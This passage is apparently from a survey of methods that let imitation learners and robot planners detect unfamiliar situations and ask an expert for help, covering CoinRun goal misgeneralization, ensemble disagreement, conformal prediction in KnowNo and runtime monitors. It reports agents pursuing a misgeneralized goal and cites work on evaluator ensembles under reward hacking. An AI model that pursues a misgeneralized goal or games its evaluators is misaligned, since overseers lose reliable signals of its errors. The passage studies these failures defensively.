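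The mentor's policy also has to be simple enough to learn. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the mentor's choice between two actions in each section is as arbitrary as a coin flip. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even if wrong actions carry an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, in keeping with local generalization, the learner's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's actions carry no risk. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that, if the mentor's policy can be anything, a learner whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

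Their positive results therefore require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that standard methods can learn. The class of drivers who brake whenever the gap is below some fixed but unknown distance qualifies, provided the inputs are not too concentrated. Like Cohen and colleagues' list, the class must contain the mentor's policy, but it can be continuous and needs no prior weights.

The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards and lasting consequences. Its motivating example has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learner can tell them apart without trying one, but asking the mentor once reveals which is better. The paper compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start, so the learner gets no credit for behaving well in a bad situation it caused. The average shortfall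 per step goes to zero without any resets. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain instead. It proves that if every input is far from familiar ones, no learner can safely find out when acting would be beneficial.

### When the distance measure leaves out what matters

The learner doesn't need to know L or how the inputs are encoded, but it does need to be given the distances between inputs. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a single number would put two very different cases close together, and the learner would apply the mentor's answer for the smaller spot to the larger one without asking. A better encoding would place the two far apart, but whoever built it would have to know about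 the jump.

If the measure omits the important feature, two inputs that differ only in that feature are at distance zero, and no positive threshold will trigger a query. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption about the measure to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. They also show that the assumption is hard to drop. Suppose the mentor takes a special action only inside one short interval, and any error is fatal. A learner that rarely asks will probably never query inside the interval, so it will err when an input falls there.

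### The coin in the wrong place

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several rules for when an agent should ask a mentor for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training and at a random place in the tests. An agent trained this way learns to run to the right and often jumps over the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Both the agent and the expert that helped it were trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) rather than by imitation, so the study does not test whether the rules detect a departure from human behavior.

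Under five of the rules, the agent asked for help when its confidence was low, as measured by its action probabilities or the raw scores behind them. All five worked better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin. A threshold that would have made it ask on 20% of steps in training also made it ask on about 20% of steps in the tests, so overall it was about as confident with the coin out of place as it had been in training.

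The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, a dedicated OOD detector. It trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new input by its distance from the center. On raw images it barely beat the confidence rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's embeddings, though its requests for help had no apparent connection to the coin.

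Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, significantly outperformed the confidence rules and roughly matched Deep SVDD. This is probably because random requests came throughout the level, so the expert could often intervene before the agent passed the coin. A higher score may therefore not reflect better detection, since a detector can improve the score just by requesting help early and often.

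To estimate how much better a rule could do, the team trained two switching policies directly in the test environment, which would not be possible in practice. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone. The policy given raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's embeddings asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. The team infers that the embeddings don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, no method that relies on those embeddings could detect that the coin had moved. An imitator's embeddings could also omit the coin if its demonstrators had always run right to reach it.

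### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger comparison with a benchmark called YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". At each step, a novice decides whether to act or let an expert act, and it can later take control back. The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid mazes from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen, and five simulated robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. Test tasks are harder or contain unfamiliar objects. The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes, and is averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

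Most of these novices were not imitators either. Those in the mazes and games learned by reinforcement learning, while the five robot novices learned from 100 demonstrations. The experts were other trained agents or, for the robot tasks, hand-written programs.

The novice can't practice with the expert before the test, so researchers have to set its threshold for asking for help without the expert. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weaker novice, used the real novice as its expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on training tasks.

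In a comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, no method came first in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly games and robot tasks. This gives some support to simple rules, but Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector tested, and it ran with default settings. In an early version of the paper, the appendix also says that Deep SVDD hands over control when the anomaly score is low, which is the reverse of the main text. This may only be a wording error, but the same error in the code would have made the detector perform worse. Given these problems and Deep SVDD's better results in CoinRun, it remains unclear whether confidence rules or OOD detectors work better.

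The results for the robot imitators were poor. In packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best confidence rule scored 0.73, against 0.83 for the weakest switching policy with access to the test environment. On the other four robot tasks, such policies beat the practical methods by at least 21% to 40%. Choosing the rules' thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most of the 19 environments, but replacing the rules with learned switching policies brought large gains in 10. Those policies usually did best when given the raw observation, which suggests that the novices' internal states held little usable information about when they needed help.

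Recent language-model agents have a related weakness. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading coding agents score 75–89% with complete instructions, but 4–24% when they have to notice for themselves that something is unclear.

### Stopping without a distance measure

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) avoid the distance measure by returning to disagreement between policies. Their imitator trains on ordinary demonstrations from one environment and also receives recordings of the same expert in the new environment, without the actions. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows what drivers saw but not how they steered. The method picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small committee of others that also fit. It uses the new recordings to choose a committee in which some member will usually disagree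 before the imitator departs from the expert. The imitator acts until a committee member disagrees, then stops or hands over control.

If the expert acts at random, small differences in probability have to add up before the imitator stops. At each step, the method adds 1 − Σ√(p(a)q(a)) to a running total, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for action a. The imitator stops when the total exceeds a limit. If one policy gives left and right 50% each and the other gives them 60% and 40%, each step adds about 0.0051, so with a limit of 0.1 the imitator would stop at the twentieth such step. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, a single step adds 1 and the imitator stops at once.

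In this setting, if the expert never acts at random, the amount of data needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the tolerated error, and with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. It no longer grows exponentially with the input dimension. If the expert does act at random, any learner that outputs a policy from the class needs a number of demonstrations that grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many.

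The expert's policy no longer has to be in the class, at least if it is deterministic. If the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in a fraction Δ of runs, the error bound grows roughly with √Δ. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Plaut and colleagues prove a comparable result. But the method needs recordings from the new environment beforehand, so it offers no guarantee under conditions that have not been recorded. It also puts no general limit on how often the imitator stops in the new environment. After a large change, it could stop in nearly every run.

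Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version on imitators trained on 30 demonstrations each. The demonstrators were reinforcement-learning agents, not people. The method handed over control in 1.6–6.2% of runs in the training environments. In changed environments, it closed 99.8% of the gap between imitator and expert in Pendulum with a 40% heavier pendulum, 98%, 89% and 61% in three Atari games with harder settings, and 51% for a walking robot whose motors had lost 60% of their torque. In four of the five environments, a plain vote among the trained policies did about as well as the carefully chosen committee.

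The method helped little when a change led to states that resembled those in training. This happened when the walking robot was shoved once at the start of a run, and the method recovered none of the lost performance. The method also failed when the policies did not differ. In one version of the Atari game Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, so imitators trained separately on those demonstrations never disagreed and the system never stopped.

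## Ensembles of imitators in simulated robots and cars

Goel and colleagues' committee vote descends from a simpler method, in which engineers train several neural networks (an ensemble) on the same demonstrations and treat the spread of the networks' outputs as a warning. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) used this spread in *EnsembleDAgger* to decide who should control a robot while it is still learning.

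### Passing control between novice and expert

DAgger is risky on a real robot because it lets a half-trained imitator drive, which could crash the robot. Interactive versions switch control between the imitator, which this literature calls the novice, and the expert within a run. At each step, the novice proposes an action, and a decision rule determines which of them acts. Labeling and retraining work as in ordinary DAgger. The simplest rule is a weighted coin flip that favors the novice more in each round, regardless of how dangerous its proposed action is.

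EnsembleDAgger replaces the coin flip with two tests, and the novice acts only if it passes both. The discrepancy rule requires ‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ, where ā is the average of the networks' proposed actions, a* is the expert's action and τ is a fixed limit. The doubt rule requires the variance of the networks' proposals to be at most another limit, χ. The discrepancy rule works only while an expert is available, because it needs the expert's action at every step, but the doubt rule needs only the networks and could keep running without the expert.

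Menda and colleagues justify the doubt rule by assuming that an expert driver keeps well away from walls, so a state unlike any in the demonstrations is probably closer to a wall. They concede that this fails where the expert has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. For example, a narrow gate on the usual route would be dangerous even though it is familiar from the demonstrations.

### Five networks and a steering wheel

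The networks start with different random weights. Training pulls their outputs together where there are demonstrations, but nothing makes the outputs match elsewhere. Menda and colleagues checked this by fitting ten networks to eight points on a wavy curve. The spread of the networks' outputs looked much like that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

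Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees to the right. The mean is 2 and the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.01)/5 = 0.004. At the next junction, two networks propose 10 degrees left and three propose 10 degrees right. The mean is again 2 degrees right, but the variance is (2 × 12² + 3 × 8²)/5 = 96. If the variance threshold χ is 1, the novice steers in the first case and the expert takes over in the second.

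Suppose all five networks have learned to steer by the ditch, as ALVINN did. When the ditch is on the unfamiliar side, they output 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees right, where the driver would steer 8 degrees left. The variance is again 0.004, so the doubt rule does not flag the 13-degree error.

The networks' average squared error equals the squared difference between their mean action and the driver's, (ā − a*)², plus their variance. For the ditch this is 169 + 0.004. At the junction, if the driver would have gone 10 degrees right, it is 64 + 96 = 160. The networks are about equally wrong in both cases, but the variance is 24,000 times larger at the junction. Variance leaves out the first term, which the discrepancy rule measures, so an expert who is present would catch the ditch error.

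### The pendulum and the cheetah

Menda and colleagues compared where each rule lets the novice act on an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, angle and speed. The novice was an ensemble of ten networks, and the expert was a control formula. They first set the limits so that both rules let the novice act in the same share of states. Under the doubt rule, these states lay around the labeled ones, while under the discrepancy rule they were scattered. This is because the novice's action sometimes matches the expert's by chance in dangerous states that the novice has never seen.

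In a second test, they fixed the limits beforehand and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With the doubt rule's limit χ at 0.001, no run failed, meaning the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert could not recover it. The discrepancy rule had failures at both limits tried, τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. However, it let the novice act in a region many times larger, so the doubt rule avoided failures partly by restricting the novice more.

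HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with 18 observed quantities and six action values. The novice had five networks, the expert was a reinforcement-learning agent, and training lasted seven rounds. Menda and colleagues tried five limits for each rule (χ from 0.02 to 0.5, τ from 0.2 to 5) and repeated every setting 100 times. For the same loss in the joint score of the novice and expert, the doubt rule produced a better novice than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules always improved the joint score over either alone, and in one setting (τ = 0.5, χ = 0.05) it also slightly improved the novice. Because the domain has no definition of a failure, they used a high joint score as a proxy for safety. They offered no method for choosing the limits.

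### Robust Imitative Planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied ensembles to driving and also used them to choose the car's path. Each network in their method, Robust Imitative Planning, takes a scene and a planned path and returns the log-likelihood that an expert would drive that path. The planner combines these log-likelihoods into one score, either their average or the lowest of them, and searches for the highest-scoring path that reaches the goal.

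For example, suppose three networks score a path straight across a roundabout at −1, −1 and −9, and a path around it at −4, −4 and −5. The averages are −3.7 and −4.3, so averaging picks the path across. The worst scores are −9 and −5, so the worst-case planner picks the path around. This planner's rule is close to Cohen and colleagues' minimum rule, but there is no guarantee that any of a handful of trained networks resembles the true driver. The planner also always picks some path, even if every path gets a terrible score from at least one network.

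High variance among the networks' scores triggers the alarm. The variance is 14.2 for the path across and 0.2 for the path around. Because the networks score paths instead of proposing one each, a fork where people go both ways does not necessarily raise the variance. The scores agree if every network assigns left and right the same probability.

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. The cars learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town, then drove on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an infraction.

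| Scene | Single network | Ensemble, best score | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy town | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |

The optimistic planner, which rates each path by the highest score any network gives it, did no better overall than a single network, so the improvement seems to come from how the planner combines the scores and not just from having more networks. It is less clear whether the average or the worst-case score works better, since the standard errors range from 5 to 23 percentage points. Even the best version failed on 58% of roundabout trips.

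To test how well disagreement tracked errors, the team collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They judged the ensemble's variance a useful detector and the single network's likelihood useless. They present this as a plot, without a recall or false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how often a driver would have received a useful warning.

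An adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries the expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, then uses the response to update the networks. Its success rate on the hardest scenes rose with more demonstrations. In some examples, the original planner detected that the scene was unfamiliar but still failed, while the adaptive version succeeded after querying the expert. Filos and colleagues warn that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and may lose what it learned earlier.

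Researchers now use Robust Imitative Planning mainly as a baseline. *Shifts* (2021) introduced 600,000 real driving scenes from Yandex's self-driving fleet for studying changes in driving conditions, and noted considerable room to improve on ensemble variance as a measure of uncertainty. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) compares a newer detector with two versions of Robust Imitative Planning on that dataset.

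### Why the members make the same mistakes

The obvious cause is that the networks share data. Filos and colleagues train each network on a different random resample of the demonstrations, but a ditch that is on the right in every recording is also on the right in every resample.

In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) approximated an ensemble by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout). They asked the expert to label only the states where the network's outputs varied most. In a car-racing game, labeling the top 20% of states was enough for a successful lap in every trial, compared with 40% of trials when states were chosen at random. But the outputs occasionally varied little even though they were wrong. The expert is then not asked for a label, and the network makes the same error in the next round. When they started with no demonstrations, 30 of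 50 rounds failed in similar ways, which they took as a possible sign of this loop.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula, derived for panels of AI judges, for how shared errors affect disagreement. If J members have errors of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. With σ² = 1 and five members, this is 0.8 for independent errors and 0 for identical ones. Adding members barely helps when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.77, going from five members to a hundred raises the disagreement only from 0.18 to 0.23 and lowers the expected squared error of their average only from 0.82 to 0.77.

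That value of ρ is realistic for large language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Wrong Together* (2026), models that simulated people shared 58% of their error variance. Much of this shared error was the same for every country, so it largely cancels when researchers compare countries. Disagreement between the models predicted errors better for those comparisons than for absolute levels.

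Engineers now usually build robot imitators by fine-tuning a large pretrained model on demonstrations, and this shared pretraining makes ensembles less effective. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to settle into the same region of solutions and lack the diversity an ensemble needs. Ensembles have also done poorly at flagging unusual language-model conversations.

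Ensembles designed to use less computation have even less diversity. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a variant that shares most of its weights between members and found that it behaved more like one network than like several. Separately trained networks did best in that comparison, but they too became overconfident on heavily corrupted test images. Their accuracy fell from 95% to 58%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under one percentage point to about 21. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) attributes the modest gains from ensembles of graph-processing networks almost entirely to more accurate predictions, not to better estimates of uncertainty.

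Even where the members differ, their disagreement may be the wrong signal for finding errors. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who could check 10% of a classifier's decisions. Ranking decisions by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking them by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the average is close to an even split. One likely reason is that a classifier often errs on ambiguous cases where all its members predict even odds. This result counts less against using disagreement for an imitator, because its demonstrators may themselves split evenly between actions.

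### When people do the task in several ways

EnsembleDAgger assumes that the expert mostly acts in one way. This assumption fails at the fallen branch, which drivers can pass on either side. If each network outputs a single angle, all five may output nearly the same one, straight into the branch, and the variance is low. If the networks can represent both options, some may steer left and others right, and the variance is high even though every driver handles the branch without trouble.

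Lee, Kang and Kuo measured the second problem in *Diff-DAgger* (2024). They trained an ensemble of five diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, to push a T-shaped block into place. With demonstrations from one expert, the ensemble flagged all the failed runs but also 89% of the successful ones. With demonstrations from two experts, one who preferred to turn the block clockwise and one counterclockwise, it flagged only 29% of the failed runs and 10% of the successful ones. The balanced accuracies were 0.56 and 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

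The method sets its alarm threshold from the variance on the training data, so more variance doesn't necessarily mean more alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest that recall dropped because the two experts' diverging plans made the training variance high, which raised the threshold and made the ensemble insensitive to states that really were unfamiliar.

Their alternative uses one policy. It adds noise to the action the policy has just generated and measures how well the policy can remove the noise, using the same loss the policy minimized in training. Both ways around the block appear in the training data, so both should give a low loss. This detector reached balanced accuracies of 0.88 with one expert and 0.76 with two. With two experts, it caught every failure but also flagged 48% of successes. FIPER instead uses entropy to measure the spread of one policy's actions, because entropy depends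 less than variance on how far apart the options are.

### When to call the expert, as of 2026

Ensembles also take more computation now that robot policies are large, because each extra member must be trained and run separately. Some recent work still uses ensembles, but small ones. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) used a two-policy ensemble as their baseline and asked whether a single policy could do the same job.

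Keller and colleagues' score measures how far the policy's current embedding is from those of its training demonstrations. With a single training example and no allowance for noise, it would be 1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²), where d is the distance to that example and ℓ sets the scale. That gives 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance ℓ, and nearly 1 far away. On simulated household tasks with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, the score did about as well as the ensemble at ranking tasks by success and at choosing when to hand over to a stronger policy, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute. The researchers also found that this test mostly measures how well a score recognizes which tasks have few demonstrations, and that chance variation between runs makes it a poor test of whether the score can pick out the risky attempts at a given task.

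*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) also uses distance instead of disagreement to decide when to query the expert. Its method, CRSAIL, lets the novice finish a run, then asks the expert to label only the states whose fifth-nearest labeled neighbor is farther away than a threshold. The threshold is set once, by the conformal procedure, from states that the first novice visited. In two of the three tasks, the chosen setting classified about 93% of those early states as novel. The query rate then falls without any change to the threshold, as the labeled set grows and the novice stays closer to labeled states.

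In the double-pendulum task, CRSAIL used 3.4% as many labels as DAgger, compared with 10% for EnsembleDAgger and 9.8% for ThriftyDAgger, which adds a learned estimate of risk to ensemble disagreement. In a pushing task, CRSAIL used 28%, EnsembleDAgger 54% and ThriftyDAgger 65%. On a hopping robot, however, CRSAIL needed 37% and ThriftyDAgger only 28%. The hopping expert usually fell after a few hops, so being close to the expert's states did not mean a state was safe. The CRSAIL paper acknowledges that the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly hold, because the novice keeps changing and successive states are correlated. Because the expert provides labels only after the run, CRSAIL reduces labeling effort but cannot stop a robot before it makes a mistake.

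*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) hands control to an operator during the run, on a real robot with two arms. Its monitor finds the moments in successful demonstrations that most resemble the current camera images, then compares the movements recorded there with those the policy is about to make. It calls the operator after two successive checks in which either the images or the movements match too poorly, and returns control to the policy after two successive checks in which both match well enough. Calling the operator and returning control have separate thresholds, which are set from six held-out demonstrations per task.

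They tested the handover on a task of opening a box's lid, in ten normal runs and ten runs with the box moved 5 cm. The monitor called for help in time in all ten moved-box runs and never in the normal ones. An adaptation of LazyDAgger, which monitors the discrepancy between policy and expert, had a recall of 40% and called unnecessarily in 80% of normal runs. RND-DAgger, which monitors novelty, had a recall of 80% and called unnecessarily in 90% of normal runs. With only ten moved-box runs, a monitor with a true recall of 75% would still get ten out of ten about one time in eighteen. The two older monitors also kept their original ways of setting thresholds, so the new monitor's better calibration may explain part of the gap.

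When Tang and Zhi removed the image check, recall fell to zero. The policy kept outputting movements that would have been normal with the box in its old place, so the movements alone did not look wrong. Without the movement check, the monitor still requested help 90% of the time but gave control back less reliably.

The operators' corrections also became training data. Over seven tasks, two rounds of corrections raised average success from 31% to 80%, with 123 seconds of operator control per task. When the operators decided for themselves when to step in, success reached 69%, with 180 seconds of operator control per task.

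A robot can be right to call for help but do so at an unhelpful moment. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only when the expert took over in a simulated task of opening a drawer and grasping an object in an unfamiliar pose. After training on the same number of expert actions, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had taken over at step 80. When the expert takes over early, most of the recording shows the drawer being opened, which the robot can already do, but a late takeover may miss part of the behavior the robot needs to learn.

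Their monitor reads the vector that a vision-language-action model passes from its vision-language part to the part that generates movements. It finds the main directions in which this vector varies over successful demonstrations, and scores a new vector by how much of it lies outside them. The method sets the first threshold from the highest score in each calibration run, then adjusts it for later runs after each takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover came too late and the method lowers the threshold. If the expert does what the policy would have done, the method raises it.

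The monitor was the best at telling failed runs from successful ones in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model, and retraining on its data gave the highest success, also in 13. None of the five rival monitors was an ensemble. In these simulations a program acted as the expert, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that it could finish the task from wherever it took over. The results therefore measure how much a robot learns from a call for help, but give little evidence about whether the call would come early enough to prevent damage.

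## KnowNo: a robot planner that asks when several actions remain plausible

Tang and Zhi's monitor and TimelyDAgger call for help while the robot is already moving. It is often easier to ask earlier, while the robot is still choosing between a few steps described in words. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a planner for this stage. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction determines which steps remain plausible. If only one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

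### From an instruction to a set of steps

KnowNo gives the language model the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few worked examples, and prompts it to write four different next steps. KnowNo then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels the options A to E in random order. It prompts the model to name the correct option and reads the probability of each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long answers, since a sentence's probability shrinks with every added word. On the tasks whose options varied most in length, the robot asked for help 79% of the time when Ren and colleagues scored letters, and every time when they scored whole sentences.

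To set the threshold, engineers collect 400 example tasks, label the correct step in each and record the probability the model gave it. The split conformal calculation then gives a cutoff that the correct step should reach in new tasks at the chosen rate. Suppose the chosen rate is 85% and the cutoff comes out at 0.20. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl stand on the counter, and the model gives these invented probabilities for two instructions:

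| Option | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Put the bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Metal bowl beside the microwave | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.03 |

For the first instruction, only one option reaches 0.20, so the robot acts. For the second, both bowls reach it, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the correct step is not among the options presented, the person stops the robot. A stricter target lowers the cutoff, and at a cutoff of 0.05 the robot would ask even about the first instruction.

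Longer tasks need a further adjustment, because if each of three steps had an independent 85% chance of being covered, all three would be covered only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole runs and scores each run by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

KnowNo is an imitator only in a loose sense, because its language model learned from human text and not from demonstrations of these tasks. The human standard comes from the calibration labels, which record the step the user wants. A step is therefore an error if this user would reject it, even if many other people would have taken it. KnowNo also relies on the spread of a single model's probabilities, so in a car it would stop at every fallen branch. This is less of a fault when the robot is following instructions, because the user can say which drawer they mean, and more demonstrations would not reveal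 that.

### An average over tasks

If new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the set contains an acceptable step at least as often as the chosen rate. The robot then completes tasks at that rate too, as long as the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step. Ren and colleagues also allow for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. To be 99% sure of 85% coverage with 400 calibration examples, an engineer has to aim for about 89%.

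The rate is an average over tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 90% of tasks are routine and 10% involve a fire hazard, and that the set contains the correct step in 94% of the routine tasks and 4% of the hazardous ones. The average is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.85, so the planner meets its target even though its set nearly always omits the correct step in the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns about this kind of difference between subgroups.

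One of Ren and colleagues' examples shows how KnowNo can go wrong on a single input. The instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with two sodas on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo's set contained only one step, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. This counted as a success because the user happened to mean the top drawer. If the user had meant the middle one, the robot would have used the wrong drawer without asking. Ren and colleagues attribute the single-step set to the language model's bias toward top drawers.

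People would prefer a guarantee for the instruction they have just given. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a guarantee cannot be exact without assumptions about the data. Roughly, a detailed input almost never occurs twice, so the calibration set contains no examples of it, and without assumptions the correct answers for other inputs prove nothing about this one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) confirms that conformal prediction can offer only trivial guarantees for individual inputs. A set that always included every option would satisfy such a guarantee, but the robot would then always ask.

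With enough examples, an engineer could calibrate separately on a large group of tasks, such as those involving a microwave, and get a guarantee for that group. This doesn't help with a rare kind of task that nobody anticipated.

### Success rates and the amount of help

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that contained unusual names ("receptacle"), vague numbers ("a few") or vague positions ("next to"). With a target of 85% and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than five alternatives did. It asked for help in 18% of tasks with unusual names, 79% with vague numbers and 69% with vague positions.

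The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total exceeds the target, which works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at some success levels. Prompting the model itself to list the plausible options worked worst, with 35% success on vague positions.

Ren and colleagues then tested two physical robots. One sorted toy food by a user's partly stated preferences, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen. They tuned Simple Set beforehand to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, so the last column gives the fair comparison. All figures are percentages.

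| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 58 of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | tuned to match | 76 | 72 | 72 of steps |
| Sorting, no help | none | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned to match | 87 | 75 | 81 of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62 | 51 | 0 |

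KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but its guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry them out. The kitchen robot failed to carry out about one correct step in seven, so it completed only 76% of tasks.

KnowNo asked for help in 67% of the kitchen tasks. The model's first choice was right in 62% of them without help, so an alarm that flagged only wrong choices would have gone off in 38%. Some of the extra questions were reasonable, since a correct guess about an ambiguous instruction is partly luck. Still, a user who has to answer questions on two out of three tasks may find it easier to do the tasks without the robot.

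### When the model is confidently wrong

The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, because calibration makes the planner ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E in the kitchen tasks. In a test without the robot, 87% of the plans made with it were still correct, but the planner asked for help in 86% of tasks.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports an extreme case in a simulated grid world, where Gemma3-1B, a small language model, gave a high probability to a wrong action on every test question before fine-tuning. With a 95% target, the cutoff fell so low that every set contained all six possible actions, and the planner asked for help at every step. A model that is confidently wrong only on rare tasks is more dangerous, because those tasks barely move the cutoff and the robot acts on its mistakes without asking for help.

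Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with an added penalty for any wrong action that was above the cutoff along with the correct one. The planner then asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the improvement came from having a better model. Both versions covered the correct plan in 98.7% of tasks.

They also tried a new environment, where the guarantee no longer applies. The grid was smaller and held traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars instead of keys, balls, boxes and doors. With the old calibration data, coverage was 98.1%, still above the target. This is encouraging, but the four kinds of task were the same, and a change that made the model confidently wrong could make coverage much lower.

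Other successors try to improve the probabilities before calibration. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether each step is feasible, and *Introspective Planning* gives the language model examples of reasoning about ambiguous tasks.

Newer language models still need a separate rule for when to ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to instructions that were often ambiguous. When they worked from images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. All three asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the effect was too weak to trigger questions reliably.

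### When no option is any good

KnowNo's fifth option handles cases where the list lacks the right step, as long as the model gives that option enough probability. It does not help when the right step is on the list but the robot cannot perform it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by building the list from movements that the robot's own imitation policy generates.

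Their system samples ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict what each would do. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and the system merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds a "none of the above" option. It then forms a conformal set as KnowNo does. If the set holds one movement, the robot carries it out, and if it holds several options, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes the controls, and that person's corrections become training data.

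Yuan and colleagues also calibrate on the least probable acceptable option, whereas KnowNo uses the most probable one. Their set should then contain every acceptable option at the chosen rate. If two drawers are acceptable, a set containing only the more probable one satisfies KnowNo's guarantee, but their guarantee requires both, so the robot asks which to use.

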